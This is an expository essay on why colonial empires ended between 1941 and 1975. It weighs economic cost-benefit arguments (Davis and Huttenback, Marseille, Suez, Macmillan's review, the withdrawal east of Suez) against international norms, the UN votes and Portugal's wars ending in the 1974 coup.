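Many politicians and historians have argued that colonial empires ended because they no longer paid. Whether a colony paid depends on whose income and expenses one counts. In the Congo, Belgian companies earned large profits from copper and diamonds, but in 1960 most of the people who would have had to fight for those profits had no share in them.

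### Who gained and who paid

Settlers gained the most relative to their numbers. According to *Colonialism on the Cheap*, a working paper on the French empire (Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues, 2024), Europeans in French North Africa made up 9 per cent of the population in 1925 but received 49 per cent of all income. In Indochina, they made up about 0.1 per cent of the population and received 9 per cent of income.

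Trading firms could profit from a lack of competition. In a *monopsony*, a market with a single buyer, the buyer can offer a low price because sellers have nowhere else to go. Federico Tadei's *Measuring extractive institutions* uses price gaps to study such arrangements in French Africa. Government budgets did not show what farmers lost when they had to sell groundnuts too cheaply, or what the firms gained.

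Colonial subjects paid most of the everyday cost of governing them. Taxpayers in the colonizing country paid for most wars, much of the peacetime defence outside India and, after 1945, some development. Conscripts gave up their time and sometimes their lives. A colony could therefore enrich settlers and shareholders while the treasury lost money on it, and it might survive that way for decades if those who profited had more political influence than the taxpayers and conscripts.

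### British profits before 1914

In *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback tried to work out who gained from the British Empire and who paid for it between 1860 and 1912. According to Balachandran's review, *Imperialism* (1990), they compared the profit rates of 482 British-owned firms operating at home, in the empire or in foreign countries. In most sectors, firms in the empire had higher profit rates than the other two groups until the early 1880s, then lower rates than both until the first years of the twentieth century. In the last decade of the study, their rates were slightly higher than those of home firms.

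The largest cost was defence, at just over £1 a year for each resident of Britain. Davis and Huttenback estimated that without an empire, and with defence spending at the level of France and Germany, each resident would have saved £0.63 of this. Direct subsidies to the colonies raised the yearly cost of empire to £0.71 a head. It reached £0.95 when they included two less visible benefits: loans made cheaper by British guarantees, and the services of the Crown Agents, who bought goods and placed loans for colonial governments.

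Davis and Huttenback also examined the shareholder registers of 260 firms. Landed and other elites, along with London businessmen, had the strongest preference for empire shares, while the middle classes paid a disproportionate amount of the taxes. Their earlier article, *The Political Economy of British Imperialism* (1982), therefore suggests that the empire moved income between people in Britain more than it brought in income from the colonies. *The Costs and Benefits of British Imperialism 1846-1914*, by O'Brien, likewise describes imperial defence as a heavy and unequally shared burden that British economic growth did not require.

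Avner Offer's *The British Empire, 1870-1914* (1993) criticised the way Davis and Huttenback had derived investors' returns from company accounts, and found that Britain's defence costs compared well with those of France and Germany. Britain paid more than its colonies, but he thought an economic theory of alliances would predict this, because in such theories the member with the most to lose pays for most of the defence and smaller members rely on it. The navy also protected British food imports and shores, so Britain would have needed much of it even without colonies.

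Both sides have to guess what Britain would have spent and earned without an empire. Balachandran mainly objects that Davis and Huttenback say too little about how trade, investment and payments within the empire fitted together, including the flow of funds back to London. Cain (1998), in *Was it Worth Having?*, also thinks the debate has been too narrow and that historians should consider the empire's effect on British society and politics.

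Whether Britain gained financially from its empire is still disputed. *Imperial Measurement*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, finds it quite possible that the empire was a net loss for Britain. The University of Sussex's *Imperial Mismeasurement* (2024) points out that many families who invested in British mills, mines and railways had interests in both domestic farming and colonial business, and historians cannot trace which income funded which investment.

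These estimates provide little direct evidence about the years after 1945, but they make it harder to argue that poor returns ended the empire. If Davis and Huttenback are right, the average British taxpayer was already losing money on the empire in 1890, when it was still growing.

### What the French Empire cost

The best-known economic account of the end of French rule is Jacques Marseille's *Empire colonial et capitalisme français* (1984). Marseille argued that protected colonial markets had sheltered old industries such as cotton textiles, while leaders of newer industries came to see the empire as a burden. Nearly all French colonies imported more than they exported, and he concluded that France must have been covering the difference with grants, loans and investment, and that this capital would have earned more at home.

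Cogneau and colleagues tested that inference by looking for the money in budget and loan records. Payments into and out of a colony must balance, so:

trade balance + French grants + French military spending in the colony − debt repayments + new loans and share capital + everything else = 0

From 1833 to 1962, excluding 1940–45, the colonies' trade deficit averaged 5.1 per cent of their combined GDP. French military spending inside the colonies, including soldiers' pay, brought in 6.7 per cent of GDP, more than enough to cover the deficit. Marseille had overlooked this spending. Cogneau and colleagues counted every payment they could find and were left with a net outflow from the colonies of 4.5 per cent of GDP, which they think was largely dividends to French shareholders and money that settlers and officials sent home.

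This last figure is uncertain because it includes every error in the other items. Cogneau and colleagues had to assume what share of its military money France spent locally. They used half during the wars of independence and 75 to 90 per cent at other times. If the share was always half, the military inflow falls to 5.1 per cent and the unexplained outflow to about 2.9 per cent. The records still do not show Marseille's large civilian transfers.

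The totals for the French state are firmer. In the table, development aid includes loans that the colonies probably never repaid.

| Period | French public spending on the empire, % of French GDP | Of which development aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–1869 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 1870–1919 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 1920–1939 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 1946–1962 | 3.18 | 0.58 |

Over the whole period, 82 per cent of the money went to the military. Algeria accounted for half of the total and Indochina for about a fifth. At the height of the two wars of independence, the empire took up to 16 per cent of central government spending.

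French West Africa cost France far less. Huillery (2014), in *The Black Man's Burden*, calculated that it took 0.29 per cent of France's annual public spending from 1844 to 1957, and only 0.05 points of that went towards developing the region. France supplied about 2 per cent of the colony's public revenue, and French officials' salaries took a disproportionate share of spending there. Her figures cover only public money, so they exclude the profits of French firms and the forced labour of Africans.

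France's empire was expensive after 1945, mainly because people in Indochina and Algeria were fighting to leave it. That expense is a better explanation for why France stopped fighting than for why the wars began. It does not explain much about French West Africa's independence in 1960, since the region cost France relatively little.

Portugal's colonial military spending rose to about 3.5 per cent of GDP between 1960 and 1974, according to a calculation that Cogneau and colleagues cite. Portugal was much poorer than France and had spent more of its income for longer, yet it did not withdraw until its own officers overthrew the government. Under the dictatorship, Portuguese taxpayers and conscripts could not vote for a party that promised to end the war.

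### From conquest to trade

Colonies might also have lost their value because governments could get the same goods without ruling the people who produced them. Erik Gartzke and Dominic Rohner developed this idea in *The Political Economy of Imperialism, Decolonization and Development* (2011). In simplified form, a metropole has an economic reason to keep a colony when:

*R* + *pL* > *C*

*R* is what the colonial power earns each year by ruling the territory, beyond what it could earn from trade alone. *C* is the yearly cost of ruling. *L* is what the colonial power would lose each year if a rival took over the territory and shut it out, and *p* is the chance of that happening.

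In this argument, industrial states expanded in the nineteenth century because steamships, quinine and quick-firing rifles lowered *C*. Their technological advantage then shrank as weapons spread and as rising wages at home made soldiers more expensive. Economic development meanwhile reduced *R*. A government can seize a mine or a plantation and force people to work in it, but it is much harder to seize the skills and organisation that a modern economy increasingly depends on.

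The other powers' behaviour determines *p*. When they put tariffs around their territories, a state that relies on foreign rubber or cotton risks losing its supply, and it may annex a poor territory just to keep a rival out. If the leading powers come to prefer open trade, the risk falls for all of them. Suppose that *R* is 2, *L* is 20 and *C* is 8. If *p* is one half, the colony is worth 12, which is more than *C*, so the metropole keeps it. If *p* falls to one tenth, the colony is worth 4, which is less than *C*, so the metropole is better off leaving, even though nothing inside the colony has changed.

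This would help explain Strang's finding that old and young colonies became independent around the same dates. It also fits the change in trade policy. In the 1930s Britain and France gave preference to goods from their own empires, and Japan and Germany set out to conquer territory that held the supplies they feared losing. After 1945 the United States used its wealth to press for lower trade barriers, and 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947.

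O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura conclude that empires were at best irrelevant to Europe's long-run growth in a world of free trade, and that the imperial trading blocs formed after 1914 were worse for Europe than open trade. Bonfatti similarly argues in *Trade and the Pattern of European Imperialism, 1492-2000* that the value of the power to restrict a colony's trade depends on how strongly other countries compete for that trade.

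The timing only partly fits the theory. In the early 1950s, French exporters still sold about two-fifths of their goods to the empire, behind protective barriers, and Britain relied on Malaya's dollar earnings. Both countries had already begun to lose colonies, though neither was yet trading in an open world. Open trade made it less damaging to leave, and this probably mattered more around 1960, when western European countries were growing fast and trading more with each other. France also found that it could give up a colony and keep much of its trade with it.

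In *Population Increase and the End of Colonialism* (1997), Herschel Grossman and Murat Iyigun argue that population growth inside the colonies eventually made them unprofitable. In their model, people divide their time between paid work and activities that threaten the colonial state or its companies, and population growth makes the second more attractive. For example, suppose output varies with land^⅓ × labour^⅔, a standard production formula that gives landowners a third of output and workers two-thirds. Doubling the number of workers on the same land raises the owners' income by 59 per cent and lowers the wage by 21 per cent, so a rebel has more to win and gives up less pay. The government must also watch twice as many people, so it needs more soldiers, and eventually the colony costs more than it earns.

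The population of many colonies grew quickly. Kenya's census counted 5.4 million people in 1948 and 8.6 million in 1962, and shortage of land was central to the Mau Mau revolt. But population growth need not lower wages if workers also become more productive. And Gabon, with about half a million people in a territory half the size of France, became independent in August 1960, less than two months before Nigeria, which had some 45 million. Population growth may help explain why some colonies became harder to control, but it cannot explain why crowded and sparsely populated colonies became independent at about the same time.

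### Equal pay in French Africa

In 1946, France made the inhabitants of its African colonies citizens, which created a new kind of expense. Frederick Cooper's *Decolonization and African Society* (1996) describes how trade unions argued that Africans, as French citizens, should receive French wages and benefits.

In October 1947 nearly 20,000 African railway workers in French West Africa went on strike to demand a single pay structure for Africans and Europeans. Most stayed out for more than five months, and they won much of what they wanted. A 1950 law extended equal benefits to African civil servants. The 1952 labour code gave wage earners in the colonies a 40-hour week and paid holidays, and family allowances followed in 1956.

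Officials had hoped that a better-paid and more settled workforce would be easier to manage. But each concession led to another comparison with France. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, a former minister for the colonies, told the French parliament in 1956 that raising living standards in the overseas territories to the French level would lower those in France by 25 to 30 per cent.

Actual spending was far lower. Civil subsidies to the whole empire averaged 0.45 per cent of French GDP between 1946 and 1962. But Teitgen was right about what full equality could cost. At its greatest extent, the empire had about twice France's population and a fifth of its GDP. Sharing the combined income equally would have left each person with (1 + 0.2) ÷ (1 + 2), or 40 per cent, of what the average French person had. No union was asking for this, but nobody could say how far demands for equality with France would go.

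A law of June 1956 gave the African territories elected governments with their own budgets. They now had to pay most local civil servants, so a union that wanted higher wages had to ask African ministers to raise African taxes. France still paid for development projects, but it had begun to distance itself from the demand for equality.

That summer the journalist Raymond Cartier asked readers of *Paris Match* whether France would do better to spend its colonial money at home. He pointed to the Netherlands, which had lost Indonesia and was prospering. In April 1961 President de Gaulle said that Algeria cost France more than it brought in, and that decolonization was France's policy because it was in France's interest. By then France had been fighting in Algeria for more than six years, so he was partly presenting a retreat as a financial choice.

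### Suez and the pound

In 1956 Britain found that it could not afford a military operation it was winning. On 26 July Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal Company, in which the British government held 44 per cent of the shares. About two-thirds of western Europe's oil came through the canal. Under a secret agreement with Britain and France, Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October, which gave the two countries an excuse to intervene and separate the armies. Their paratroopers landed at Port Said on 5 November, and the main force arrived by sea the next day. The troops quickly took the town and moved about a quarter of the way down the canal.

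Britain had promised to exchange pounds for dollars at a fixed rate of $2.80. When holders of pounds feared that the rate would fall, they sold, and the Bank of England had to buy the pounds with its dollar reserves. The reserves fell by $279 million in November, to $1.97 billion, just under what officials considered the safe minimum. Egypt had blocked the canal by sinking ships in it, so Britain also needed more dollars to buy oil from the Americas.

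Britain needed American support to borrow from the International Monetary Fund. President Eisenhower, who opposed the invasion, withheld that support until Britain agreed to leave Egypt. Harold Macmillan, the finance minister, had been one of the invasion's keenest supporters, but on 6 November he urged his colleagues to stop it. The fighting ended at midnight. Britain announced its withdrawal on 3 December, and a week later the Fund approved $1.3 billion in credit.

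Money was one of several pressures on Britain. The Soviet Union had made threats, the United Nations had called for a ceasefire, and Israel and Egypt were ready to stop fighting, which removed the excuse for landing troops. France was less exposed financially because it had arranged its own credit from the International Monetary Fund in October, but it could not continue without Britain.

Egypt was already independent, so Suez was a failed attempt to recover informal control. The British withdrawal from Africa had begun before the crisis. Sudan became independent in January 1956, and in September Britain set the date for Ghana's independence. The crisis showed that a colonial power with a weak currency needed American consent for a large military operation. Egypt reopened the canal in April 1957, and British ships were soon using it again and paying the tolls to Egypt. This outcome fits Gartzke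 and Rohner's theory well, because Britain could buy the passage that it had tried to secure by force.

### Macmillan's profit and loss account

Macmillan became prime minister in January 1957 and within weeks asked for "a profit and loss account" for each colony. He wanted to know whether Britain was likely to gain or lose financially and economically if the colony became independent. He also asked officials to weigh the political and strategic consequences.

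The officials reported that the economic arguments were fairly evenly balanced and unlikely to decide whether a colony should become independent. Britain would save some money on grants and administration, but many new states would still need British aid. Most trade would probably continue if the new governments were friendly and kept using the pound. Leaving before a colony had a workable government could bring disorder and damage Britain's investments and reputation.

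Officials answering Macmillan's question could find no economic loss large enough to justify fighting to keep a colony, and no saving large enough to justify leaving one in a hurry. His question is sometimes taken as proof that Britain gave up its empire to save money, but their answer supports only the more limited conclusion that political judgements could decide the timing. The colonies' dollar earnings also became less valuable to Britain as the dollar shortage eased, and at the end of 1958 Britain made the pound convertible again for foreign holders.

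Ministers also considered the burden of conscription. In April 1957 the British government announced that it would end compulsory military service and rely on a smaller professional army. It called up its last conscripts in 1960. With a smaller army, Britain could not easily have kept large garrisons in several rebellious colonies at once.

### East of Suez

By the mid-1960s Britain had given up nearly all its large colonies but still kept forces "east of Suez", mainly in Aden, the Persian Gulf, Malaysia and Singapore. Between 1963 and 1966 it helped Malaysia resist armed raids by Indonesia, and at the peak it had more than 50,000 servicemen in the region. The defence minister, Denis Healey, considered the campaign a success, but it was expensive, and Britain paid much of the cost in foreign currency.

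Harold Wilson's Labour government first tried to reduce these commitments slowly. In July 1967 it planned to leave Malaysia and Singapore by the mid-1970s and remain in the Gulf. Then holders of pounds began selling them again, and on 18 November the government cut the pound's value from $2.80 to $2.40. To make the lower rate work, it had to reduce spending at home. On 16 January 1968 Wilson told parliament that British forces would leave Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf by the end of 1971.

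The United States had used financial pressure to force Britain out of Egypt in 1956, but it now asked Britain to stay in the Gulf. American forces were fighting in Vietnam, and Washington did not want to take over Britain's role as well. The rulers of the small Gulf states were also alarmed, since British forces protected them from larger neighbours. Sheikh Zayed of Abu Dhabi offered to help pay for the troops, who cost roughly £12 million a year to keep in the Gulf.

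Healey dismissed the Arab sheikhs' offer to pay for the Gulf garrison, rejecting the idea of British soldiers as their hired men. The garrison's expense was not the whole problem, since the offer should have covered it. Wilson's statement also brought back charges for medical prescriptions and delayed raising the school-leaving age, which angered his own party. Ministers needed defence cuts large enough to persuade Labour members of parliament to accept these cuts at home.

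## The international rejection of colonial rule, 1941–1975

The cost of holding a colony depends partly on how other states regard it. Before 1914 the colonial powers recognised one another's conquests and mostly agreed not to arm one another's subjects. In December 1960 no member of the United Nations voted against a resolution calling for a speedy end to colonialism. Scholars agree that opinion changed, but they disagree about whether the change helped to end colonial rule or whether governments condemned colonial rule only once they had found it too expensive.

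### The Atlantic Charter

In August 1941, four months before the United States entered the war, Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt met off Newfoundland and agreed on eight principles for the post-war world. The third supported "the right of all peoples to choose the form of government" they lived under, and the return of self-government to those who had lost it by force. In *'Free and Equal Partners in Your Commonwealth'*, the historian Mark Reeves reports that Churchill had drafted the words about restoring self-government, probably without thinking of British colonies. Leo Amery, the minister for India and Burma, saw the danger at once and wrote in his diary that Britain would "pay dearly" for "all this fluffy flapdoodle".

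The day after the Charter appeared, Clement Attlee, then deputy prime minister, told West African students in London that he believed its principles would apply to all the peoples of the world. Churchill disagreed, telling parliament on 9 September that he and Roosevelt had been thinking "primarily" of European nations under Nazi rule, and that self-government in British territories was "quite a separate problem", as Hansard records. Padmore (1942), a Trinidadian journalist and campaigner against colonial rule, concluded that the right to self-government applied only to the white peoples of Europe.

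Two days after Churchill's speech, the Labour MP Reginald Sorensen told Amery that the speech had caused "very great dismay" (Hansard, 1941). In November Sorensen pointed out that India's Central Legislature had asked for the Charter to apply to India, and that the colonial government had not opposed the motion. Roosevelt said in February 1942 that the Charter applied to the whole world, but he did not press Britain to act on it. By late 1944, when the American military wanted to keep Pacific islands taken from Japan, he was describing the Charter as a very distant objective.

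U Saw, the premier of Burma, welcomed the Atlantic Charter as "a charter of liberties for all peoples of the World". In October 1941 he went to London to ask for a promise of self-government on the same terms as Canada, and Churchill's government refused. On his way home U Saw contacted Japanese diplomats in Lisbon, and the British detained him for the rest of the war. Nnamdi Azikiwe, a newspaper editor who later became Nigeria's first president, made a similar case in London in 1943.

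Both men had been in anticolonial politics long before 1941, and Reeves argues that the Charter was a useful tool for them rather than an inspiration. He criticizes Manela's account of Wilson's speeches on the same grounds. Robert Sherwood, who had written speeches for Roosevelt, later remarked that "when you state a moral principle, you are stuck with it" (quoted in Dickinson College's *August 14, 1941*). In the short run, Churchill conceded almost nothing because of the Charter, but colonial politicians could now quote a British prime minister against British rule.

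### What the UN Charter required

The United Nations Charter of 1945 dealt with colonies in three chapters. Chapter XI covered all "non-self-governing territories". In Article 73, the states that governed these territories agreed to develop self-government and to send the UN regular information on economic, social and educational conditions. The article did not mention independence or require political reports. In 1946 eight states submitted a list of 74 such territories.

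Chapters XII and XIII covered trust territories, most of them former League mandates. Their rulers had to prepare them for "self-government or independence". A Trusteeship Council could send missions to inspect them and receive petitions directly from the inhabitants, neither of which the League's commission could do. The Charter also barred the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and colonial powers argued that this rule covered their colonies.

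Newly independent governments attacked this defence by appealing to human rights. Reus-Smit, in *Human rights and the social construction of sovereignty*, calls this method grafting, in which campaigners attach a new claim to a value their audience already accepts. UN members had accepted in 1945 that human rights belonged to everyone regardless of race, but colonial subjects plainly did not enjoy them equally. The new governments could then easily argue that a people had to govern itself before its members could be secure in their other rights.

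India, Pakistan, the Philippines and several Latin American states were prominent in drafting the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two covenants that followed. Pakistan's delegate wanted a code of conduct that would apply "not only in international relations but also in domestic affairs". If human rights limited what a state could do at home, they also limited what France could do in Algeria, which it considered part of France. The first article of both covenants, adopted in 1966, gives all peoples the right of self-determination.

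Western governments accepted much less of this argument than the texts suggest. The historian Kenneth Cmiel, cited in *Self-Determination, Human Rights, and the End of Empire in the 1970s*, found that Western nations in the 1970s still did not regard self-determination as a fundamental human right.

### Bandung and the votes of new states

In April 1955 Indonesia invited 29 Asian and African governments to a conference at Bandung, in Java. According to Klose's *Decolonization and Revolution*, their closing statement condemned colonialism as a breach of the UN Charter and human rights and demanded its immediate end. The delegates had argued about whether Soviet control of eastern Europe counted as colonialism. They settled on condemning colonialism "in all its manifestations", a phrase each side could interpret in its own way.

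Algeria's FLN, then five months into its war against France, sent observers to Bandung. That September, several of the governments represented there asked the UN General Assembly to discuss Algeria. France objected that Algeria was a domestic matter. The Assembly voted 28 to 27, with five abstentions, to put Algeria on its agenda, and the French delegation walked out. Although the FLN could not defeat the French army, it could use the Assembly's session each autumn to embarrass France.

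A single vote could decide a question in the UN General Assembly, and new states soon added many more. Every member has one vote, whatever its size. Important decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, so more than a third of those votes can block them. In 1945 the UN had 51 members, four of them African. Sixteen countries joined in December 1955 under a bargain between the superpowers, and 17 more joined in 1960, all but one of them African. By the end of 1960 the UN had 99 members, 26 of them African.

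Once a colony became independent, it gained a vote in the UN General Assembly and could sponsor resolutions about the colonies that remained. Nigeria became independent from Britain on 1 October 1960 and was sponsoring a resolution against colonialism by December. Strang found that independence spread from one colony to the next, and Assembly votes were one way this could happen.

### Resolution 1514

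The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, put colonialism on the UN General Assembly's agenda in September 1960. The UN's official account of the debate, *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, records that the Soviet draft demanded independence for all colonies "forthwith". Forty-three Asian and African states proposed their own text, partly, as Tunisia's delegate explained, to keep the question out of the struggle between East and West. The sponsors included all 17 states that joined the UN that year, and only ten of the 43 were founding members.

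The Assembly rejected the Soviet demands by 35 votes to 32. It also rejected, by 47 to 29, a Soviet amendment that would have set a deadline of the end of 1961. On 14 December it passed the 43-state text as Resolution 1514, by 89 votes to none. Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, Spain, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. All but the Dominican Republic governed dependent territories, as did the Netherlands and New Zealand, which voted in favour.

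The resolution declared foreign subjection a denial of human rights and called for immediate steps to transfer power in the remaining territories. A lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation, it said, "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It also condemned any attempt to break up a country's territory. In practice, the right to independence therefore belonged to each colony as a whole, within borders that Europeans had mostly drawn, and not to a region or people that wanted to leave it.

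General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding. The American delegation had wanted to vote for the text, but President Eisenhower told it to abstain after Macmillan appealed to him. The British delegate complained bitterly about Soviet hypocrisy, but said his government already accepted that colonialism, insofar as it meant the permanent subjection of one people to another, was outdated. He pleaded for time, pointing out that 14 British territories had fewer than 100,000 inhabitants.

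### Could arguments end colonial rule?

The political scientist Neta Crawford makes the fullest case that they could in *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002). She starts from the premise that coercion is expensive. A state can force others to comply for a while, but in the long run it needs them to cooperate, or at least not to obstruct it, so it must give them reasons. A practical argument of this kind has a goal, a belief about how to reach it, and a conclusion about what to do, and opponents can attack any of these.

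By the 1920s the official argument for colonial rule was roughly that colonized peoples ought to advance but could not yet govern themselves, so a more advanced state had to govern them for now. The mandates made that argument public and raised the question of how long such rule should last. India's independence made it harder to believe that colonized peoples could not govern themselves, and Resolution 1514 declared that this no longer mattered even if it was true. Crawford holds that ethical arguments explain decolonization better than power politics or economics do, though she concedes in the chapter *Alternative explanations, counterfactuals, and causation* that the economic and balance-of-power explanations are powerful.

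In *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory* (1987), the political scientist Robert Jackson described many new countries, particularly in Africa, as independent largely by international courtesy. His later work, *States and Quasi-States* (1990), distinguishes negative sovereignty, the right to be free of outside rule, from positive sovereignty, the ability to govern and provide for one's citizens. A nineteenth-century ruler who lacked positive sovereignty soon lost negative sovereignty too, whereas after 1960 a government that could barely control its own capital kept its seat at the UN.

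Rhodesia was the opposite case. Its white-minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965 and controlled most of the country for years, but no state formally recognised it. Differences in power do not explain why weak governments were recognised when a stronger one was not. In *The Weight of Ideas in Decolonization* (1993), Jackson argues more broadly that changing norms helped end colonial rule.

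The independence of Nauru, a Pacific island of about 6,000 people, is hard to explain by the expense of ruling it or by resistance there. Australia ran it as a trust territory together with Britain and New Zealand, and farmers in the governing countries received its phosphate below the world price. Nobody on the island was fighting. Its leaders took their case to the Trusteeship Council, the UN General Assembly asked for independence by 31 January 1968, and Nauru became independent on that day. Perhaps no large colony shows the effect of international opposition as clearly, because in large colonies a government could always expect trouble if it stayed.

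### Citizens at home and subjects abroad

In *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation*, Strang explains why the change in ideas troubled Britain and France in particular. He reasons that everyone a king rules is his subject, wherever they live. A sharp distinction between the home country and its colonies appears only when political authority is supposed to come from the people, because then someone has to decide who counts as the people. He argues that the British, French and American empires broke down from this tension between theory and practice, while the Spanish and Portuguese empires, organised on dynastic principles, dissolved under outside pressure.

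In his view, the legal gap between citizens and subjects mattered least of the widening gaps, because colonial courts often left disputes among colonized people to local law. The gaps in political and social rights mattered more, as Europeans at home gained the vote and then pensions and health care.

Britain and France gave critics of colonial rule different forums. British colonies had their own legislative councils, where elected members could ask for more power and eventually for full self-government. France brought colonial deputies to Paris, where they could ask for equality with French voters. French politicians would not accept full equality, because the colonies had more inhabitants than France. In 1946 the veteran politician Édouard Herriot warned the French parliament that France might become "the colony of its former colonies".

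This tension took a long time to have an effect. French men had the vote from 1848, and an elected republic conquered most of French Africa. Voters in 1890 evidently accepted governing people who could not vote. Citizenship at home became a problem for colonial rule when large numbers of colonized people used the language of citizenship and other governments supported them, and both happened mainly after 1945.

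### A late and selective norm

A *norm* is a shared standard of acceptable conduct. Sceptics think that states adopted the norm against colonial rule when it suited them, and the dates partly support this view. The 17 countries that joined the United Nations in 1960 were independent before Resolution 1514 passed, so it cannot have freed them. Britain and France had by then decided to leave most of Africa, so their abstentions and the speeches did them little harm.

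Both superpowers also applied the principle mainly to the other side. The British delegate told the Assembly that the Soviet Union had forcibly absorbed 22 million people since 1939, and he called Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia the world's "three newest colonies". The Soviet army had crushed a revolt in Hungary four years earlier. The United States spoke of a "new colonial system" in eastern Europe but was much gentler with its own allies. In 1961 President Kennedy's government voted with the Soviet Union to criticise Portugal over Angola. It then softened its position, largely to keep an air base in Portugal's Azores islands, where its rights were due to expire at the end of 1962.

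In December 1961 India invaded Goa, a Portuguese colony on its west coast, and took it within two days. India's delegate cited Resolution 1514 to defend the invasion. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for India to withdraw. Six years earlier, India had co-hosted the Bandung conference, where governments pledged to settle disputes peacefully.

The norm's selective use shows that it did not restrain a superpower. It could still harm a weaker colonial power by changing what others were willing to do to that power. In 1965 the UN General Assembly invited all states to give "material and moral assistance" to liberation movements in the colonies. A neighbouring government that let guerrillas train on its territory could then claim to be carrying out UN policy. Such condemnation raised the cost of colonial rule, so norms and cost are not wholly separate explanations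 for its end.

### Portugal's three wars

Portugal is the best test of these explanations because it had nearly every weakness that should have made it leave. It was among the poorest countries in western Europe, and most of the UN General Assembly condemned it year after year, yet it fought for 13 years to keep its African colonies. If persuasion had been enough, Portugal should have begun to withdraw around 1960, and if money had been decisive, it should have given up sooner than France.

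António de Oliveira Salazar had ruled Portugal as a dictator since the early 1930s. His government responded to the new norm by renaming the colonies "overseas provinces" in 1951, and after joining the UN in 1955 it claimed to have no non-self-governing territories to report on. The Assembly rejected that claim on 15 December 1960, the day after Resolution 1514. Salazar's censors and political police prevented the kind of public argument that the war in Algeria caused in France.

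The first war began in Angola in early 1961. In March, rebels in the north killed hundreds of settlers and many of their African workers. Portuguese troops and settler militias responded by killing many thousands of Africans. Revolts followed in Portuguese Guinea and Mozambique.

| Colony | Start of the war | Length to 1974 | Troops on Portugal's side, 1973 | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | 1961 | 13 years | about 65,000 | November 1975 |
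| Portuguese Guinea | January 1963 | 11 years | about 32,000 | September 1974 |
| Mozambique | September 1964 | 10 years | about 51,000 | June 1975 |

The total of nearly 150,000 men was about three times the number in 1961. Portugal recruited about two-fifths of them in Africa. The rest were about 1 per cent of Portugal's own population, roughly the same share as France had sent to Algeria, but Portugal kept its men deployed for longer. Conscripts served for up to four years, usually including two in Africa. At its height, military spending took around 40 per cent of the government's budget. More than a million people emigrated in these years, many illegally and some to avoid the army.

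International pressure made Portugal's wars harder to fight but did not stop them. Communist states armed its opponents, and newly independent neighbours sheltered them. But France and West Germany sold Portugal aircraft, and it remained in NATO throughout. In July 1970 Pope Paul VI received the leaders of the three main liberation movements. This humiliated a government that presented itself as the defender of Catholic civilisation, but it kept fighting. Spain, also a dictatorship, by contrast gave up Equatorial Guinea without a war in 1968, when it wanted votes in the Assembly for its claim to Gibraltar.

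### The captains

Voters could not remove Salazar's government, but it needed a few thousand career officers to keep returning to Africa. By the early 1970s many captains had served three or four tours there. Few young men still wanted a military career, so the army had to put conscripts in command of companies. In July 1973 Marcelo Caetano, who had succeeded Salazar in 1968, let these temporary officers become regulars after a short course and counted their wartime service towards seniority. Captains who had spent years at the military academy found that former conscripts would overtake them. They began meeting in secret to protest, and within months they were discussing how to overthrow the government.

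Portuguese officers also remembered Goa, where in 1961 Salazar had ordered a garrison of fewer than 4,000 men to fight the Indian army to the last man. When its commander surrendered, the government punished him and several of his officers. Officers in Guinea, where the war was going worst, expected to take the blame for another defeat. General António de Spínola, who governed Guinea until 1973, later reported that Caetano had told him he would prefer an honourable defeat there to negotiating with the rebels.

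In February 1974 Spínola published a book arguing that Portugal could not win by military means and should form a federation with its colonies. Caetano dismissed him. On 25 April the captains' organisation, the Armed Forces Movement, seized Lisbon in less than a day. Hardly any unit defended the government, though the political police fired on a crowd and killed four people.

Spínola became president and still hoped for a federation, or at least a slow transfer of power after referendums, but he could not bargain for either without an army willing to fight. Soldiers in Africa saw no reason to die for a policy that Lisbon had just abandoned, and many units arranged local truces or refused to go on patrol. The liberation movements would not discuss anything short of independence, and they had little reason to. More than 80 states had already recognised Guinea-Bissau, which the PAIGC had declared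 independent in September 1973. On 27 July 1974 Spínola signed a law that accepted the colonies' right to independence, and two months later he resigned.

Neither expense nor foreign opinion had been enough to make the dictatorship leave. But both prolonged the war for the officers who had to fight it, and left independence as the only outcome other states would accept. The officers also had career motives. The government fell because they stopped cooperating, as Robinson would have expected local chiefs and clerks to do, although these men were Portuguese.

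In Angola three rival movements were already fighting one another, with help from the superpowers and several neighbours. On 10 November 1975 the last Portuguese high commissioner transferred sovereignty to "the Angolan people", without naming a government, and sailed for Lisbon that night.

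## Conquests and inequalities that did not end

When Portugal left Angola in November 1975, the descendants of European settlers still governed the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Moscow still governed Tashkent, which Russian troops had taken in 1865, and China governed Xinjiang and Tibet. To tell which common features of the newly independent colonies ended colonial rule, researchers must compare those colonies with conquests that lasted.

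### Where settlers became the majority

The main difference between the settler colonies that lasted and those that failed is who lived there. The population shares below are rounded, and the Australian ones are partly guesswork because the 1901 census left out most Aboriginal people.

| Territory | Year | European descent, % | Indigenous, % | Settler rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1900 | 88 | 0.3 | Continues |
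| Canada | 1901 | 96 | 2 | Continues |
| Australia | 1901 | 96 | 2–3 | Continues |
| New Zealand | 1901 | 94 | 5–6 | Continues |
| South Africa | 1960 | 19 | 68 | Ended 1994 |
| Algeria | 1954 | 10 | 90 | Ended 1962 |
| Rhodesia | 1969 | 5 | 95 | Ended 1980 |
| Kenya | 1962 | 0.6 | 97 | Ended 1963 |

The first four countries all became independent of Britain, but this did not undo the conquest. As *Decolonization as Moment and Process* points out, independence there ended European rule over people of European descent, and the new states went on dispossessing the original inhabitants.

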